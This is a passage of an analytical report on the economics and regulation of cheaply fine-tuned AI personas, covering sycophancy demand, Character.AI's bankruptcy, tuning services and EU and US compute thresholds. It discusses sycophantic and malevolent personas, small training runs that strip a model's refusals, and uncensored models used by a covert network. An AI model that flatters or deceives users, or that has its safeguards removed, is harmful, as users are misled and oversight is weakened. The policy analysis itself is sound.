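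Cheng and Reshidi don't test this theory on real users. It assumes that the user understands the company's policy and that the company can set that policy precisely during training. One point in its favour is that it predicts sycophancy will vary by subject. They cite a study in which models gave in to a supposed expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

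If the theory is even partly right, existing flattery won't go away just because users don't demand more of it. For that to change, users would have to check welcome answers as often as unwelcome ones, which takes effort and offers little satisfaction.

### The users who want more

Cheap tuning matters most for people whose preferences are far from the average, and they can be overlooked when only averages are reported. Suppose that users' ideal levels of flattery, on the scale from 0 to 10, follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 2.3% of users would then want a level above 9. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, so that share would amount to 23 million people.

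A company with one assistant for everyone has no reason to make it very flattering, but a company that specializes in users who want flattery might. If it can earn $1 per user, it needs 500,000 users to recover a fixed cost of $500,000, but only 5,000 to recover $5,000. If it skips testing and spends only $50, it needs 50 users. Cheap tuning can therefore lead to very flattering assistants even if the average user dislikes them and the large companies show restraint.

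Nobody has measured how large this group is. Conlon and Schwardmann report average preferences, and Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed how much people favoured the sycophantic chatbot. Their experiments also involved a single session, while a taste for constant approval might develop over months. But many people do take personal matters to an assistant. In surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

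Open models are already so plentiful that supply is not the obstacle. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) counted more than 300,000 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, in August 2023. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied about two million models there. The site hosts models of every kind, from translators to image generators, so these totals are only an upper limit on the number of personas it offers. They also don't measure use, and may include models that nobody downloads.

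### Character.AI

Character.AI shows that many people want to choose a chatbot's persona, and that building a business on such personas can be hard. Its app lets people chat with thousands of characters, many made by other users. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, writes that the characters served young users as friends, therapists and romantic partners. State attorneys general say the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

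Earlier in 2026, the company settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale because of the children's data.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which the New York investment firm Octave Advisors had set up weeks earlier, won the bankruptcy auction for the Character.ai app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values its bid for the brand, apps and AI models at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash and that the deal includes the user accounts. Disney separately bid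 $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. According to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026), a court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go ahead.

The bankruptcy suggests that an audience for personas can be worth surprisingly little once lawsuits and investigations come with it. It doesn't show that people had lost interest in such characters, since 21 million accounts is a large number for a specialist app, even if not all of them belonged to active users. Nor does it show that flattery in particular attracted people, who also came for stories, jokes and company.

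The winning bid is about $1.70 per American account, excluding the 2.1 million accounts of minors, and that price includes the models and the brand. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, so the price per real user is higher, but it is still close to the $2 that a newcomer might spend on advertising to attract one user. An investor can retrain the companions to have a new character for very little money, and buying a failed company's audience may be the cheapest way to get one.

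## Who sells model customisation, and who keeps the profit?

Cheap tuning lets many more firms sell custom assistants, but few will probably make much profit from them. If a firm can train a persona for about $50, its rivals can copy it for about the same. Companies that own something harder to copy, such as private data or an existing audience, are more likely to profit. OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning service, while Thinking Machines, a much younger company, earns most of its revenue from such a service.

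### What each layer sells

A firm that sells a finished persona may depend on several other companies for its model, training, hosting and data.

| Seller | What it charges for | What a customer keeps on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of closed models, such as OpenAI | Training, where they offer it, and all later use | The training data, but not the tuned weights |
| Makers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba with Qwen | Usually nothing for the weights | The original model and any tuned version |
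| Managed fine-tuning services, such as Tinker | Text processed in training and in use | The adapter, if the base model is open |
| Cloud platforms, such as Microsoft Foundry, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock | Training, hosting and use | The training data, but not the tuned weights of a closed model |
| Suppliers of human data | Contracts for judgments or written examples | The data they have already delivered |
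| Sellers of finished assistants, such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters in law | Access to the assistant | Their own documents, but not the assistant |

Switching providers is hardest for customers who have tuned a closed model. Qian and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads its data and the tuned model stays on the provider's hardware. To switch, the customer has to train a different model and test it again. Customers who tuned an open-weight model can move it to another host. Sacra, an investment research company, notes in its profile *Thinking Machines* that downloaded weights bring the seller no hosting revenue.

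Training a persona brings in little money compared with running it. Qian and colleagues cite older OpenAI prices of $6 per million tokens to tune a model called Davinci and $12 per million to use the result. At those prices, a persona trained on six million tokens would earn OpenAI $36 once. 100,000 conversations with it, at 1,000 tokens each, would then bring in another $1,200.

Preparing the data can cost far more than either. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours on the 30,000 legal questions for its assistant CoCounsel, or eight minutes each. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work would cost $400,000. Training a small model on that many examples would cost about $5 at the rate in *Balancing the Budget*. Most of the money in such a project therefore goes to lawyers and engineers, not GPU owners.

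### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in 2024, at $25 per million training tokens, and promised to keep investing in customisation. Less than two years later, it began to close the service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its public list of planned closures.

| Date | Who loses the ability to train |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never used the service |
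| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

OpenAI kept the January date when it updated the list in late August, so as of early December, active customers have about a month left. The notice covers only the self-serve platform, so OpenAI may still make private arrangements with large customers.

Tuned models will keep running after January, but only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October. The same removal list included davinci-002, from the line of models that Rozado used for RightWingGPT. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 to customers with a tuned GPT-4, but they won't be able to tune it on the platform after 6 January.

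In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer worried that they had wasted money tuning GPT-4.1 mini. As of late July, OpenAI hadn't announced a shutdown date for that model. The company normally gives at least six months' notice, so the customer should be able to use the tuned version until at least January 2027. Unlike the owner of a tuned Qwen model, however, the customer can't move it to another host.

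### Why OpenAI may have closed it

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. Customers and people at other companies have suggested further reasons.

| Possible reason | Did OpenAI give it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models follow instructions and formats better | Yes | Plausible, though less so for personas |
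| Prompting is cheaper and faster | Yes | True for a new or little-used assistant |
| Fewer uses require tuning | Yes | No usage figures in the email |
| GPUs are scarce | No | A guess by a forum user |
| OpenAI wants fewer products | No | It announced several other closures within a month |
| Tuned models carry risks | No | An outside consultant's opinion |

OpenAI's reasons for recommending prompts over tuning are strongest for customers who tuned a model to fill in forms or produce a fixed format. They are weaker for personas, which a model usually maintains better after training, and for busy assistants, where a long prompt can cost more than a training run. OpenAI also has a financial interest in recommending prompts, because it charges for every token in them.

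Sawers reports a broader explanation from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks the market has split. A few companies, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, with their own staff and GPU clusters. Everyone else now improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged. If he is right, simple tuning services have lost customers in both groups. But Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both benefit when companies spend money on prompts, tools and tests.

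Better models can't fully explain why OpenAI is dropping tuning. On 3 June, OpenAI announced that it would also close its platform for testing models, its store of reusable prompts and Agent Builder, all on 30 November. Companies that rely more on prompting still need to store and test prompts. OpenAI therefore seems to be cutting back its developer products in general, and tuning may have been an easy one to drop.

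The GPU theory is plausible too, since demand for AI chips exceeds supply and every tuned model gives OpenAI a reason to keep an old base model running. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant quoted by Sawers, says tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. He seems to mean business risk. Nothing in the email suggests that OpenAI was worried about harmful personas, and closing the service also removes one chance to screen training data.

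### Microsoft's extended support

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, Foundry. On 26 February 2026 it announced longer support for tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila, 2026). Anyone who became a tuning customer by 31 March could keep training these models until at least the end of September and use the tuned versions until 31 March 2027. Customers can tune GPT-4.1 models for as long as the base model is available, and can use the tuned versions for another year.

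Microsoft wrote that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two GPT-4o models. That is a small number of heavy users, which fits Voss's picture of a divided market. It also explains why a cloud company might support old models for longer than their maker does, since a few hundred large accounts can pay for the support. But the announcement came ten weeks before OpenAI's notice, and it only postpones the customers' problem, because they still can't take the weights with them.

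Despite OpenAI's withdrawal, businesses can still tune some closed models. In May 2026, Sawers noted that Google's Gemini was available for tuning through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

### Thinking Machines gives its models away

Thinking Machines, run by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, opened its tuning service, Tinker, to everyone in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026 the company added its own open-weight model, Inkling, with 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but the company recommends it as a base for customisation, partly because customers can tune it on Tinker.

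Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines isn't trying to make money from Inkling itself. It earns revenue from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. A free model can attract people who then pay to train it.

The company demonstrated this by having Inkling tune itself to never use the letter "e", which prompting alone can't reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the test and the training data, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. OpenAI told its customers that they need tuning less, while Thinking Machines chose an example that still requires it. Both companies have commercial reasons for their emphasis, and whether tuning is the better choice depends on the task.

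Since customers can download their adapters, Thinking Machines has to keep those customers through price and convenience. It can still gain a short head start with each new model by offering it first on its own service, Tinker. It released Inkling 2 Small only there on 5 November, and promised in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. By 21 November it had also released Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that runs on a laptop (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). Someone who runs a persona on that model at home doesn't need to pay for hosting.

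FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites a September TechCrunch report that put Thinking Machines' revenue above $100 million a year. Its own estimate for the autumn is $125 million to $175 million a year, mostly from Tinker. These figures don't show whether Tinker makes a profit, because Thinking Machines has to pay for GPUs and staff.

Open weights also help competitors, who can use data from Thinking Machines' Inkling to train their own models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company itself used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in Inkling's last stage of training.

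### How a developer and a specialist might share revenue

Two economic models help explain how falling tuning costs could affect profits. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. The developer and specialist first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to quality a, and the specialist improves it by b.

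In a simple version, revenue equals the final quality, a + b, and each further improvement costs more than the last:

developer's profit = s × (a + b) − c0 × a²

specialist's profit = (1 − s) × (a + b) − c1 × b²

The developer's share of the revenue is s. The parameters c0 and c1 determine the costs of building the general model and adapting it, respectively.

Each company keeps investing until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. The developer therefore stops at a = s / (2 × c0), and the specialist stops at b = (1 − s) / (2 × c1). If the developer took all the revenue, s would be 1 and the specialist would do nothing. A developer that can dictate the terms therefore has to balance a larger share against a better product. Putting the two efforts back into its profit gives

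developer's profit = s² / (4 × c0) + s × (1 − s) / (2 × c1)

When c1 is at most c0, this is highest at

s = 1 / (2 − c1 / c0)

If adaptation is more expensive than that, the developer prefers to keep all the revenue.

The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company. In it, c0 is 1, amounts are in millions of dollars, and the developer chooses the split.

| Cost of adaptation, c1 | Developer's share of revenue | Total revenue | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
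|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 2.63 | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 25.13 | 12.56 | 6.31 |

As adaptation gets cheaper, the developer's preferred share of the revenue falls toward half, but its profit rises. It accepts a smaller share because the specialist then makes the product much more valuable. In the last three rows, the developer still gets about two thirds of the combined profit, because the specialist pays for most of the improvement out of its own share.

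The developer's share depends heavily on bargaining power. With c1 at 0.1, the developer would take 53% of the revenue if it chose the split, 35% if the two companies agreed to earn equal profits, and nothing if the specialist dictated the terms. The last result shows a weakness of the simple version, which lets a specialist build a product without a general model underneath, something a persona maker can't do. The simple version also lets revenue grow without limit as adaptation gets cheaper, whereas a real assistant eventually runs out of new users.

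Laufer and colleagues also allow for many specialists, some of which improve the model before selling it, while others sell it unchanged or stay out of the market. Cheap tuning should lead more firms to improve the model. A firm that only puts its own name on someone else's assistant would be selling it unchanged, and would have little to offer once customers realised they could get the same assistant directly.

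### One provider and two competing firms

Qian and colleagues study competition between specialists. One provider sets a price for tuning and a price for use. Two firms then decide how much data to train on, see how good each other's assistants are and set their own prices. More data makes an assistant better, but the costs of preparing it and training on it rise with the square of the amount. Customers prefer whichever assistant is better or cheaper, and some buy neither if both are poor or expensive.

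The table gives the paper's results for three policies and for a fall in the cost of computing.

| Change | Consumers | Provider | Competing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competition on price | Gain only if computing or data preparation is expensive | May gain or lose | May gain |
| More competition on quality | Always gain | Gains | Lose |
| Subsidies for computing | Gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if costs are already low | May gain | May gain |
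| Cheaper computing | Gain | Gains | May lose |

More price competition can hurt consumers. Low prices make each new customer worth less to the firms that sell tuned assistants, so they spend less on tuning and their assistants get worse. The model provider cuts its fee to encourage tuning, but when costs are already low, the cut doesn't make up for the loss of quality.

The last row is the most relevant to cheap tuning. If computing gets cheaper, both firms can afford to improve their assistants. If they improve equally, neither takes customers from the other. Better assistants may attract some new customers, but the firms can still lose overall, while the provider collects fees from both.

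These results depend on there being only one provider and on the tuned model staying with it. With open weights, neither condition holds. The paper's main example of a provider, OpenAI, will soon stop selling self-serve tuning, so the theory now fits Gemini on Vertex AI or Claude on Bedrock better. Personas are also a problem for the theory, because more data doesn't necessarily improve them and customers may disagree about what "better" means.

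Some Chinese cities subsidise computing for AI companies, and Qian and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to half the cost. That would save less than $25 on a $49 persona, which is unlikely to change anyone's plans. Helping customers judge quality seems more promising, because otherwise a maker who skips testing can undercut one who pays for it. The US Federal Trade Commission has already acted against DoNotPay, which advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" but didn't live up to the claim.

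### Base models, private data and audiences

The strongest models are likely to come from a few companies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for these models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can, because it spreads the high cost of training over more users. Talent, data and computing power are also scarce. They expected intense competition among companies selling less advanced models.

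Their second prediction has held up better so far. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete at the top in late 2026, so no company has a monopoly. Most personas don't need a frontier model, though, and their makers can choose among many free models. In the terms of *Fine-Tuning Games*, a specialist with several good free alternatives can refuse a bad split of the profit, so the owner of an ordinary base model has little power to demand one.

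This could change, because only a few companies can afford to train good open-weight models and give them away. Fortune reports that Meta, once a leader in open models, has begun to focus more on closed ones, and that some American companies are turning to free Chinese models to save money. Makers can keep using weights they have already downloaded, but if companies stop releasing new ones, the free models will fall behind and the owners of closed models can charge more.

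Private data gives some specialists a more lasting advantage. *Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises two examples from the Financial Times. A version of the open model Kimi 2.6 tuned for legal work matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. A model that a hedge fund trained on how its investment staff work made almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models at a fourteenth of the cost. (CMS assumes the legal figure refers to the cost of training, but the cost of use seems at least as likely.) The fund's rivals can rent the same GPUs, but they don't have its records or its staff's experience. CMS also asks whether employees will help train a model that might replace them.

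Most personas have no such protection, because anyone can write a similar description and train on it. In the circular market described earlier, makers keep adding personas until each one just covers its fixed cost, so the savings from cheaper tuning go to users instead of makers.

A company with an audience is in a much better position. If a platform with 10 million users spent $5,000 on a new persona and earned an extra 10 cents each from a tenth of them, it would take in $100,000. It could also wait until a newcomer's persona proved popular and then copy it. Vipra and Korinek warned that makers of foundation models could extend their power into the products built on them, and OpenAI already sells its models to companies that compete with its own ChatGPT.

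Cheap tuning spreads the ability to make personas much more widely than the profit from them. As long as good open-weight models remain free, companies that already have users will probably gain more from custom personas than the owners of base models. Firms with valuable private data can also do well, but they are selling knowledge that few others have, and the persona is a small part of the product.

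## Do rules based on training compute reach a cheap change of persona?

Rules based on training compute don't cover a cheap change of persona. In Europe, someone who modifies an open model normally takes on its developer's legal duties only if the modification uses hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as a $49 persona. California and New York set even higher thresholds. A system prompt uses no training compute, so no training-compute threshold could apply to it. Lawmakers wrote these rules with weapons and cyberattacks in mind, and there are good reasons not to extend them to a model's manner.

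### Why regulators count operations

Regulators care about what a model can do, which is hard to measure. The European Commission enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that deals with general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. It decided that a precise list of the necessary abilities wasn't feasible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it from two numbers it already has:

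training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change. Developers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. The Commission accepts either method if the developer thinks the result is accurate to within 30%.

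Developers also have to reserve hardware in advance, so they know before a large run whether it will cross a threshold. Large runs are expensive, which limits their number. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, with another 126 possible cases. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose at this level. An agency can keep track of a few hundred models, but not the roughly two million of all kinds that Hugging Face hosts.

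### The one-third test

The Act's rules for general-purpose models bind only the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and first puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier, such as someone who tunes a downloaded Llama, becomes a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

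A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

The last stage of the *Open Character Training* recipe trains an eight-billion-parameter model on about 12 million tokens, by the earlier estimate. That takes 6 × 8 billion × 12 million, or 5.8 × 10^17, operations. Training Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7.5 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 2.5 × 10^23, over 400,000 times the compute used in that last stage. Even the fallback figure for an ordinary model is 58,000 times as much.

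Adding the DPO stage's six million tokens raises the persona's total to only 8.6 × 10^17 floating-point operations. Compute used to run the teacher model doesn't count, because below the systemic-risk level the Commission includes only compute that directly updates the weights. LoRA also needs somewhat less compute than the formula gives, because the original weights stay fixed.

For most conventional models, size makes no difference to the test. If the original developer trained P parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains on d tokens, the modifier becomes a provider when

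6 × P × d > (6 × P × D) / 3

The 6 × P cancels, leaving d > D / 3, so the modifier has to train on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost $2.3 million at Tinker's rate for a model of this size. The requirement grows as developers pretrain on more text. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its modifier would need 12 trillion tokens, a million times as many as the persona's transcripts contain.

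The expensive preference tuning of 2022 would also have fallen far short of the compute threshold, since tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. (OpenAI was tuning its own model, so it would have been the provider anyway.) Cheap tuning therefore didn't create this gap in the rules, but it has greatly increased the number of people who can take advantage of the gap.

System prompts and persona vectors count as zero training compute, whatever they make the model do. The July 2025 edits to Grok's prompt, for example, would have added nothing to any measure of training compute.

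### Has the test changed in 2026?

The one-third test appears unchanged since 2025. The European Commission's help desk for the Act still gave it, with both fallback figures, in April 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, but the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, mostly concern deadlines, banned uses and high-risk systems. The firm gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on AI models, though the 10^23 threshold it describes is the one from July 2025.

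The 10^25 threshold is more likely to change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it because tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission hadn't committed to an update. A higher threshold would also raise the fallback figure for people who modify the most advanced models, so they would fall even further below it.

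The one-third mark isn't an absolute limit, because the guidelines aren't legally binding and the underlying question is whether the change is significant. In principle, the Commission could decide that a small adapter had significantly changed a very capable model, for example by removing its refusals. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and it mentions no case other than passing the one-third mark. Someone who tunes a chatbot to be sarcastic is therefore unlikely to be treated as a provider.

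### Who is responsible for a tuned assistant?

Suppose a small company downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models, tunes it to flatter people and sells it as a companion app in the EU. Several sets of duties could apply.

| Who | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, as the model's provider | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data; technical documents too, unless the open-source exemption applies |
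| Alibaba, if the model posed systemic risk | All of these, plus evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model |
| The small company, as the seller of the app | Making sure users know that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious |
| The small company, if it passed the one-third mark | Documents about the modification, and a copyright policy and data summary for the new training data |

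CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a similar company, whose branded chatbot is built on another firm's model, as the provider of an AI system. "Provider" is the Act's term for whoever puts the finished product on the market. According to Mayer Brown, the duty to tell users about the AI applies to systems launched after 2 August 2026.

Heavier duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, begin in December 2027. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose change makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. A companion app would not normally be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation among nine prohibited practices. That ban applies to a system regardless of how little training it took.

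Crossing the one-third mark would change little for the small company. It would have to describe its new training data, but it wouldn't have to test whether the app flatters or misleads people. Only those who modify a systemic-risk model would have to evaluate the result. Lowering the mark without changing the duties would therefore produce more paperwork about personas but little evidence of how they behave.

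It is less clear who counts as the modifier when the training happens on another company's hardware. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor and mentions fine-tuning through an API as an example. A business that tunes Gemini through Google's cloud never holds the weights, which suggests that Google could remain responsible for the tuned model. Tinker's customers can download their adapters, which suggests that the customers could be responsible instead.

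Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In this example, those powers apply to Alibaba as a model provider, but they don't apply to the small company's persona because the company is far below the one-third mark.

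### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely follows California's law, with a few differences. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

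AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including fine-tuning as well as the original run. The table shows how far a persona built on Llama 3.1 8B falls below the European and American thresholds.

| Threshold | Operations | What counts | Shortfall |
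|---|---|---|---|
| EU modifier test for this model | 2.5 × 10^23 | The modification | About 430,000-fold |
| EU fallback for an ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | The modification | About 58,000-fold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | Original training and tuning | About 13-fold |
| Frontier model in California and New York | 10^26 | Original training and tuning | About 130-fold |

The last two gaps are much smaller only because they include Meta's original training. Even if Llama were large enough to count as a frontier model, someone who changed its persona would probably not become a frontier developer. Both laws define a frontier developer by the computing that person "has used, or intends to use" for training, and someone who only changes a persona has used almost none. Many of the duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, also apply only to developers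 with annual revenue above $500 million.

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An assistant that flatters a million people or favours one political party doesn't fit this definition, however much compute its maker used.

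The differences between New York's and California's laws don't affect whether they cover a cheap change of persona. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of enforcement.

California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to keep them focused on models and developers at the frontier, so a threshold low enough to cover persona changes seems very unlikely. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require new laws, but that concern doesn't extend to flattery or political slant.

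### What a fine-tuning service can screen

In 2022, anyone who wanted to tune one of the strongest closed models had to go through its owner. A company that tunes a closed model on its own servers knows who is paying and can read the training data before tuning starts. It can also test the tuned model, monitor how people use it and switch it off.

These checks are possible, but they may not stop anyone. Rozado trained RightWingGPT through OpenAI's service, and the Levers team used the same service to train its reward model for persuasion. Both were openly published research projects, and OpenAI may have had no reason to refuse them. A filter for weapons instructions would not flag 578 conservative answers to political questions. The training data for the malevolent persona might be even harder to catch, because many of its answers were only subtly wrong.

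Nobody can reliably run these checks on downloaded weights. Meta can't see what people train a private copy of Llama to do, or recall the copy. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it. The same would apply to CopyCop's copies of Dolphin or Lexi, the uncensored Llama models it probably used.

Tinker falls in between. Thinking Machines could turn away a customer or reject a training file, but it can't monitor an adapter that runs elsewhere. A rejected customer could also rent a GPU and run the final training pass on it for about $1.11.

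A model's owner can also try to control tuning by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that owners limit the kinds of fine-tuning customers may do and reserve the right to audit them. This could work for a business with a few known customers, but it is harder with open models, because the European Commission's guidelines grant the open-source exemption only to models that people can freely modify. The licence may still include narrow, proportionate safety restrictions on use. Restrictions also work only if the owner can find the people who break them, and the threat of a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to deter a covert network with Russian military backing.

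OpenAI's self-serve tuning service closes to its last customers in January 2027, and the effect on oversight depends on what they use instead. If they move to an open-weight model on their own hardware, OpenAI can no longer see how they train or use it. If they switch to system prompts on OpenAI's API, they still send their instructions to the company with every request, so OpenAI could screen the prompts and close accounts. Checks at the API are therefore a much better way to oversee a prompted persona on a closed model than a compute threshold.

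### The case against lower thresholds

A new persona usually changes a model's manner much more than its abilities. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address abilities that could cause a catastrophe. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the Commission gives a similar reason for letting most developers modify models without taking on a provider's duties. By this reasoning, the thresholds need not cover a sarcastic or partisan chatbot.

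A threshold that covered the example persona would have to be less than a millionth of Llama 3.1 8B's training compute. It would also cover a huge number of harmless adapters, such as translation tools and the Flemish party models. Even one day of paperwork would cost a modifier far more than making the persona.

Regulators would struggle too. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a lower threshold brought in 50,000 modified models a year, each staff member would have to handle about 1,400, or more than six every working day.

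A compute threshold also can't separate good personas from bad ones. Maiya and colleagues trained the loving and malevolent personas with the same recipe and similar amounts of data, so any threshold that covered one would cover both. It would still miss someone who produced the malevolent persona with a system prompt. This objection is stronger than the one about cost, because hiring more regulators wouldn't fix the problem.

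The case for leaving cheap modifications unregulated is weaker when the original model has dangerous abilities. Removing a model's refusals may not add any abilities, but it can give people access to those the model already has. A small training run could therefore raise the risk from a powerful open-weight model while using far less compute than the one-third threshold.

In its guidelines, the European Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should be able to anticipate at least some effects of smaller modifications. For open-weight models, the best time to do so is before release.

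But these risk assessments apply only to models with systemic risk, and a capable model can stay below the 10^25 threshold. For example, training a conventional model with 30 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations. The best open models for consumer GPUs are not far behind the frontier. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, and it may need to do so more often as small models improve.

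## What can overseers still check once a persona is in use?

Overseers can still check how a persona behaves and how it reaches people, however little its maker spent on training. These checks work best on companies that have a public product and money to lose. Overseers can rarely apply them to covert networks abroad or to models that people run at home.

| Rule | Who enforces it | What it covers | Who can avoid it |
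|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | National authorities | Manipulation or deception likely to cause significant harm | Makers of personas that mislead or flatter without serious harm |
| EU disclosure duties | National authorities | Whether people know that they are dealing with AI | Makers who lie and are hard to find, such as CopyCop |
| California's companion chatbot law | Injured users, by suing | Suicide risk, honesty about being AI, protection of minors | People who run a companion on their own computer |
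| New York's companion chatbot law | The state attorney general | Suicide risk | The same people |
| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general | Harmful or deceptive products | Makers too small to be worth suing |
| US federal purchasing rule | Federal agencies, as buyers | Political neutrality | Anyone who doesn't sell to the government |

### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

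The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it down into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Someone sells, launches or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, so that people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
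4. The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

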